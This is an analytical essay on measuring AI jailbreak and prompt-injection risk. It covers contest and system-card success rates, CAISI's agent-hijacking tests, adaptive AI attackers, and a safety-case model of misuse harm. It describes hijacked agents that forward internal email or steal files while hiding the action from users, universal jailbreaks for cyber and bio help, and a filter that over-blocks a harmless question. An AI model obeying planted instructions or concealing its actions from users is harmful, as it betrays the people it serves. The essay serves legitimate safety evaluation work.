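*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The UK institute's experts had often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, though with inside information. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, which is compatible with both figures because its search was limited to fixed combinations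 and couldn't find an attack outside them.

The price also doesn't cover attacks that work on only a few requests, so a narrow jailbreak wouldn't count on the leaderboard even if its consequences were serious. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

A price per jailbreak, like a figure in expert hours, should be reported with the rate at which the models refuse harmless requests, because a company could also do well by blocking too much. FAR.AI doesn't report that rate. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 harmful prompts before Claude Fable 5 could answer, even without a jailbreak. That was right for those prompts, but Gleave says the system also treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model.

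### The Minimal Standard and newer models

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found combination of the blocks from reliably producing usable help with these weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only static attacks, and FAR.AI says meeting it doesn't make a model secure. Failing it is more informative because it shows that a developer hasn't matched defences its competitors already use.

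To reach the standard, FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters on requests and replies and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Gleave would choose monitoring if he could have only one layer. He says that even after a model is jailbroken, its reasoning usually still contains the harmful plan in explicit form, where another program can catch it.

A minimum standard makes sense because attackers can choose their target. Someone who fails to break Claude can try Grok, so one company's $14,200 bound gives limited protection while a comparably capable model costs $58 to break. Open-weight models are cheaper still. FAR.AI left them out of the first version of the leaderboard, but Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

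The standard will be harder to interpret once developers have trained against it. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, which helps them repair the weaknesses but also lets them prepare for these 67 blocks. A better score next time could mean stronger safeguards in general or just better protection against these blocks. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks periodically, and the results would be more convincing if it kept some new blocks secret until after each test.

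FAR.AI also promised to add models as companies release them, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the four from July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security company, includes newer ones. It puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into dollars per universal jailbreak because, like the 4.4% in Anthropic's automated test, they don't show how many attacks are reusable.

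## Hijacking AI agents with many attempts and with AI attackers

A price per jailbreak fits an attacker who pays for each request to a model. In a prompt injection, the attacker can write one text and leave it where many AI agents will read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send this email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and every agent that summarises it is at risk.

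### Encounters and victims

An encounter is one occasion on which an agent reads the planted text. If the agent obeys with probability p, the expected number of victims is

victims = encounters × p

With p = 0.5%, 100,000 encounters produce 500 victims, although each user has only a 1 in 200 chance of becoming one. In the formula C(n) = F + cn, c is the cost of sending one more email, which is close to zero, so this attack is scalable in Herley's sense.

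Even if each attempt has only a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts is practically certain to succeed at least once, so a best-of-k rate is a poor measure of the harm. The success rate per attempt is more useful when the attacker wants many victims.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

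An attempt was one text tried on one model in one scenario. Contestants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 passed, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. On Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attacks that caused a harmful action also left no sign in the reply. A 0.5% success rate therefore implies that roughly 2% of attempts hijacked the agent. In 100,000 encounters, about 2,000 agents would be hijacked, and about 500 of those would give the user no sign of it.

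These figures average over thousands of different texts, most of which never worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If one text in a hundred works half the time and the others never do, the average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who sends an untested text to 100,000 agents will probably hijack none of them, while one who first finds a text that works can expect to hijack 50,000. Dziemian and colleagues also removed duplicates, so their rates don't reflect how often an attacker could reuse a text that works.

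The contest was easier than a real attack in other ways. Contestants could read the conversation their text would enter, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending emails has to guess what each agent is doing, and an email provider may notice the same text arriving 100,000 times. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

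Not knowing which model the victim uses may be less of an obstacle for attackers. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against every other model, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One participant's attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

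### New attacks and repeated ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment with both better attacks and repeated ones. The institute's staff used the AgentDojo benchmark to attack agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

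Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, practising on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. On workplace tasks they hadn't practised on, their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking tasks, so they didn't depend on the workplace setting. CAISI doesn't say how many hours the red-teamers worked, so we don't know how much effort the increase of 70 percentage points took.

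To measure the effect of repetition separately, CAISI tried each attack 25 times for five harmful goals. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough. In about a fifth of cases, all 25 attempts failed, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between cases.

The 80% figure applies to an attacker who can keep targeting one person's agent. If the attacker instead sends the text once to each of 25 people, the 57% figure applies, which means about 14 victims.

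The harm to those victims would depend on the attacker's goal. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that stealing data had a low success rate but serious consequences, while getting the agent to run a malicious script was likely to succeed and very damaging. It therefore recommends reporting results for each goal as well as the average.

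### What counts as an attempt in a system card

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gave success rates for up to 100 attempts, according to notes titled *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 stops at 15 attempts and uses a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests.

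| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

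Each attempt here is one run of a ready-made attack. Gray Swan selected 1,804 contest attacks that transferred well between models and did not revise them for the models in the table, so the attack set is static. Anthropic counted only five successes against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.16%. At the measured rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be as high as 7%, so how safe the model looks depends on whether the test uses 15 attempts or 100.

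Anthropic acknowledges that fixed attacks can give false reassurance, and it also reports tests with Shade, an AI attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. The September card has results for two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are for models with extended reasoning turned on. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

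| Model | Probes | Earlier attacker | Longer-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
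| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Both versions of Shade had the same 200 attempts at the same scenarios. They differed mainly in how much the attacker was trained beforehand, and the extra training raised the attempt-level rate 34-fold on Opus 5 without probes. The number of attempts doesn't reflect this training, which is part of the fixed cost F.

The number of Opus 5 scenarios broken at least once rose much less, from 27 to 40. An attacker who wants many victims would care more about the change in the attempt-level rate. Even with the probes on, 100,000 encounters at these rates would produce 390 victims with the earlier attacker and 18,210 with the later one. Real attacks would be harder, because Shade trained on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers the longer-trained version of Shade a useful stress test, not a realistic threat.

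The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags. In the test with the longer-trained attacker and no probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks in that test came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test in February 2026, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's September test of the same kind used 14 scenarios, so they are less precise than they look. In the September test, two of 2,800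 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1.

Attacks that all fail in a test could still succeed against many users. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts hijacked Fable 5.1 in a web browser. If the true success rate were 0.27%, a test of that size would still find no hijackings about one time in twenty, and 100,000 encounters with such attacks would leave about 270 victims.

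### AI attackers that revise each attack

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested AI attackers that learn during the test, whereas Shade does much of its learning beforehand. The benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, a coding assistant must keep a previous user's password secret. In another, a model that decides which papers a conference accepts must ignore false review scores planted in an author's reply.

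An ordinary language model plays the attacker. It writes an attack, sees the response and the result of an automatic check, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts fresh each round, as an agent might with each new email. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all played both roles across 945 battles. The table shows how often each defender had lost by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
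|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Attacks succeeded in only three of 945 battles in the first round, but in 108 within 15 rounds. These are revised figures, and in the conference abstract Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. A broader automatic check, which looks for protected text even inside quotations and refusals, finds 152 successes.

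Learning from the responses to earlier attempts clearly made a large difference to the attacker's success in a test by Jain and colleagues, beyond any benefit from having more tries. In three scenarios, they compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses with one that couldn't, giving both the same limit of 15 attempts. The attacker with this history won 13 of 36 battles, while the one without it won none of 36. With so few battles, the true success rate without the history could be as high as 10%.

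Scale AI's red-teamers did this kind of tuning to a single goal by hand. Here, a battle took less than seven minutes of running time on average, with no human work. The whole experiment took about 104 hours of running time, or roughly one hour per success. People still had to write the scenarios and decide what counted as success, and a real attacker would have to do some of that too.

An attacker who can practise only on a private copy needs attacks tuned there to also work on the victim's agent. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying the full series of inputs from each of 62 successful battles, without further revision. The attacks succeeded again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% on the other two.

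These attacks transferred much less often than the contest's attacks on its strongest model. One reason may be that the AI attackers exploited weaknesses particular to each target. Opus revealed the password in 9 of 15 battles, and the other two models did so once each. Gemini accepted the paper in 8 of 15, and the others never did. Only 12 of the replayed series came from battles against Opus, too few to settle the question.

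### The gap between attacker and target

The choice of attacking model mattered about as much as the choice of defender. As the attacker, Opus won 53 of 315 battles, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule behind such differences, using chat jailbreaks instead of agents. After retraining the attacking models to stop refusing, they tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target on 50 HarmBench prompts, using four automated methods, including PAIR and Crescendo.

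As a measure of capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. Average success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score. For a given target, it followed an S-shaped curve,

log(s / (1 − s)) ≈ u + vδ

where s is the success rate, u and v are constants fitted to that target, and δ is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, after converting both scores with the same log formula. Across most of the targets, success fell quickly once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker.

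Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do. They represented a person by an exam score of 89.8% and predicted that people will succeed less often as models improve. The forecast assumes that a person's ability stays fixed, but red-teamers can use newer models to help them attack.

The evidence that more capable models are harder to attack is weaker for agents. Across the contest's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and vulnerability (−0.31), which could easily be due to chance. They think the developer's training matters more. In Anthropic's coding test, Sonnet 5, from a less capable line of models, resisted the longer-trained attacker far better than Opus 5. Even in the chat study, four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety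 training can outweigh capability.

An attacker model's success also depends on whether it refuses to attack. GPT-5.4 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but won fewer than half as many battles as an attacker. Jain and colleagues left the attackers' safety training in place and name refusals as a limit of the benchmark. Refusals might explain GPT-5.4's poor record, though the study didn't test this.

### What a larger budget still buys

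The AI attackers gained less from later rounds. The second and third rounds added an average of 16 successes each, and the last five added fewer than five each, although the total was still rising at the round limit. Using all three attackers instead of the best one tripled the number of battles but yielded only 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks.

The success rate of jailbreaks also rises more slowly as attempts add up. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried 30 ready-made attacks on GPT-5.2, starting with those that had previously worked best. The success rate was 36% after one attempt, 69% after three and 77% after five. When GPT-4o chose the order to suit each request, the rates were 39%, 74% and 79%. Some slowdown is inevitable in this design, because the best attacks are tried first and the easiest requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones.

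Successes on each model in the Gray Swan contest grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which appears to contradict this. But the contest counted every new text that worked, including those for scenarios that someone had already broken. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 broke only 13 of 37 scenarios. Contestants would have broken about 30 if they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success.

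Extra attempts therefore bring diminishing returns for an attacker who needs to break one more scenario, but the returns diminish much less for one who is collecting attack texts to send out. Improving the attacker can also help more than giving it extra attempts, as the two versions of Shade show, though Anthropic doesn't say what the longer training cost.

### Fewer people, and more work for each of them

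Human attackers may be getting harder to find as AI attackers improve. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team the leading models. The best performer in the company's first contest, in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules. Skilled contestants could usually break even the strongest models within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than attacking a chatbot, because the attacker has to set up a test environment and work out how to get the agent to read a text.

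This is one executive's impression, and the only figure offered is evidence against it. About 15,000 people joined the contest's online community, and that number hasn't fallen, though Fredrikson says it would have without a lot of work to keep members engaged. Membership is a poor measure of how many people still attack models seriously. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

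Expert attention seems to have become more expensive, or at least developers seem willing to pay more for it. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. This is weak evidence of a shortage of expert attention, because a larger contest would also cost more for other reasons.

A shortage of volunteers would make contest results harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, so a success rate could fall because a few of them stopped competing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are especially valuable for models that already resist known attacks. Amateurs are least likely to succeed against those models. Fewer volunteers would not necessarily mean fewer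 criminals, because criminals hope to earn more than prize money and can use a program to revise their attacks.

### Whether the line between manual and automated still holds

Comparisons of manual and automated attacks have become harder to interpret. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) tested several kinds of jailbreak on an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Existing human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 8% of 50 HarmBench prompts, Crescendo on 56%, and a new automated search on 90%. But the 8% comes from a fixed set of jailbreaks, and nobody attacked the model by hand. The automated search also relied on human choices, since the researchers had picked its five kinds of revision from nine candidates.

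The other automated attackers also took human work. Anthropic describes Shade as a combination of search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams wrote attacking programs that all used the same small language model. The best and worst programs' success rates differed by 23 percentage points because of what the teams had built around the model.

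The distinction between hand-tuned and automated attacks still shows how much human time an attack takes, but it no longer shows how closely the attack fits its target, because a program can now revise an attack for each scenario in minutes. In a test report, "automated" alone could mean a fixed list of old attacks or an AI attacker trained on the exact scenarios in the test.

Jain and colleagues point out that human red-teamers can pursue strategies that AI attackers are trained to refuse. This remaining advantage has little to do with skill, and it lasts only while the attacking model keeps its safety training. Panfilov and colleagues removed that training from 22 models for their study.

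## From red-team effort to an estimate of misuse risk

Expert hours and dollar costs measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the safeguard will let through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that harm from the effort required to get past the safeguard.

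A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of the term from the UK Ministry of Defence. Developers can argue that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, or that safeguards stop people from using it for that purpose. Clymer and colleagues assume the model is dangerously capable, so their argument depends on the safeguards.

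### From red-teamers' hours to expected harm

In the proposal, a hypothetical developer has to show that its model's contribution to the expected harm stays below a threshold. The attackers are novices who work alone, have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spend more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a list of the requests such a person would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get answers with the safeguards on, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the model gives without safeguards. The developer records how many hours each red-teamer spends to get a given number of answers, then combines the results into a curve, E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. In the notation used for attacker effort, the simplest curve would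 be E(r) = F + cr.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some idea of what a real curve looks like. The four people who passed all eight levels of Anthropic's public demonstration needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33. After passing seven levels, they still spent at least three hours on the eighth, so c was well above zero.

The next step is to estimate how much this delay matters. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of success after t days with an unguarded model, and let Q be the number of requests the novice makes per day. With the safeguards on, the novice reaches the same point E(r) days later:

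p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Some attackers will give up during the delay. If f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue, a is the number of projects per year and D is the harm from each success, the expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model, subtracts R for a world without the model, and compares the difference with the threshold. (The paper's formula for the world without the model uses the unguarded curve, which looks like a misprint.)

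### The same safeguard with and without a universal jailbreak

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, 100 people start a project that requires answers to 40 questions, and half of those still working give up every 30 days. Anyone who gets all 40 answers has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 20 days with an unguarded model and 150 days without AI. The developer's threshold is 0.1 extra successes a year.

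The safeguard adds three days per question for an attacker who tunes every request by hand, or 120 days in total. Finding a universal jailbreak takes six days, and using it adds no further time.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year | Extra successes compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 150 | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 63% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
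| Safeguard, every request tuned by hand | 140 | 3.9% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Safeguard, attacker finds a universal jailbreak | 26 | 55% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Safeguard, attacker already has a universal jailbreak | 20 | 63% | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The safeguard meets the threshold only if attackers have to tune every request. Tuning one request takes three days and finding the universal jailbreak takes six, so a test with a single question would make the universal jailbreak look slower.

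Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. This safeguard delays an attacker who needs one answer by only three days.

### What free queries leave out

The three days per question could come mostly from account bans. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and each takes a minute. A tester with unlimited free queries needs an average of 100 minutes per answer. Now suppose the provider flags every failure, bans an account after 20 flags, and makes people spend four hours getting a new account. If p is the chance of success per attempt, τ the time per attempt, B the time lost to each ban and m the number of attempts before a ban, the expected time per answer is roughly

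(1/p)(τ + B/m) = 100 × (1 minute + 240 minutes/20) ≈ 22 hours

That is almost three eight-hour working days. With the same filters and the same success rate per attempt but no bans, getting all 40 answers would take about eight days, and the model would predict 5.2 successes a year instead of 0.39.

Rate limits work similarly. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" allowed 10,000 attempts for each request, which would take 200 days under a limit of 50 a day.

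Bans need monitoring that connects one attempt with the next, because a filter that judges each message separately has no record of earlier failed attempts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) finds that even a filter that keeps a record and groups similar messages won't stop repeated attempts by an attacker who adapts to it. Bans also affect some legitimate users. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of the bans.

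Actually banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

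Bans and rate limits mostly slow the search for a jailbreak. An attacker who already has a universal jailbreak may be able to finish a project with only 40 messages, few of which trigger a filter. Quick patching is more useful against this attacker because it can disable the jailbreak before they finish.

A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, before a daily patch arrived, but Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker can use only a few answers a day. Their test therefore applies a patch after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If attackers can collect all the answers on the first day and use them later, this test overstates the value of patching. Anthropic accepts that someone might get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without AI, but considers sustained help the more likely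 threat.

### How fast the developer must respond

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release because universal jailbreaks can spread. Red-teamers would search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. If the forecast risk rises towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

In a simulated deployment, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. Risk rose gradually because attackers still had weeks or months of other work to do, and it passed the threshold after three months. A one-month response was therefore fast enough, but this result depends on the simulation's illustrative numbers.

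In the invented example, taking a month to fix a published jailbreak would be far too slow. If people start projects evenly through the year, about 11 of them are partway through at any time. Suppose they all get the jailbreak on the day it is published and continue from the question they have reached. The expected number of successes before the fix is about 0.01 if the fix takes one day, 0.16 if it takes ten days and 1.0 if it takes 30. The ten-day figure already exceeds the allowance for the whole year.

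Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, its researchers retrained the filter on variations they generated from the earlier jailbreaks. The success rate of the later jailbreaks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new filter could take days. The retrained filter also blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on a set of difficult biology problems, up from 17.9%.

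Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February 2026, it reported that it had learned of none since May 2025, but that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped. It had also given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

Restricting access is faster but disruptive. The US order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

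### Are red-teamers and attackers alike?

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they represent, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the developer. They also let red-teamers see how each answer scored, which a novice couldn't see. These choices should make the measured effort lower than a typical novice would need, so the estimate should overstate the risk rather than understate it.

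Red-teamers may still do worse than some attackers. Scale AI's red-teamers struggled with biosecurity questions because they lacked a technical background. Real attackers may also be more capable than the novices in the proposal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that five of the cases involved researchers doing biological work that could help weapons development. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, described them as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. A safety case about lone novices does not show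 how well the safeguards work against a state.

There is even less evidence about how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate this, but their estimate can determine whether a model passes. In the invented example, hand-tuned attacks add 0.08 successes a year when half the attackers give up every 30 days. With the same red-team results, the figure would be 0.006 if half gave up every 15 days, and 0.22, more than twice the threshold, if half gave up every 60 days.

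The formula also assumes that AI changes only the time a project takes, and that the number of projects stays fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. A public jailbreak could also increase the number of projects by attracting people who would not otherwise have started one.

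The success curves are uncertain as well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-teamers usually stop when the model produces harmful content and rarely check what people could have done with an ordinary web search. Anthropic has run such a comparison, in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans written with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those written with only the internet scored 25%. But every participant made critical errors, so the scores can't be used as probabilities of success in the formula.

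### Attackers who switch to a weaker model

The invented example so far leaves out an option familiar from FAR.AI's leaderboard: attackers can switch to a less protected model. Suppose they can finish in 60 days with a weaker, unguarded model. A quarter of them would persist that long, so there would be 2.5 successes a year. Few would instead spend 140 days tuning requests to the stronger model. The stronger model's safeguard therefore prevents 3.8 of the 6.3 successes an unguarded version would allow, rather than the 5.9 that the first table implies.

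*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures how much a guarded model helps an attacker beyond what a weaker, unguarded model can do. It also warns that attackers can combine the two models by asking the guarded one only the difficult questions that look harmless. A red-team test that counts only forbidden answers would miss this attack.

The choice of baseline can also hide risk. If every company compares its model with those already on the market, each new release may add little risk even as the total keeps growing. Anthropic's 2025 report avoids this by comparing its models with the tools attackers had in 2023.

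### Use by developers and governments

The UK AI Security Institute helped write the proposal, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as one possible path. Developers could instead show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, or society could prepare for misuse, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's 2025 report makes much of the same argument but doesn't calculate expected harm. The company says it can't confidently quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Instead, it asks whether it has identified the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. This avoids false precision but makes it harder for an outsider to say what result would have stopped the release.

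In 2026, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that also doesn't estimate expected harm. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A public jailbreak gets the full score for ease of access, and the developer can raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't include the number of attackers or how long they will persist.

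A safety case also has to show that the safeguards are running. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company raised that rating to low in August. For eleven months, its filters had blocked nothing on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and talked to its models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar gaps it didn't know about.
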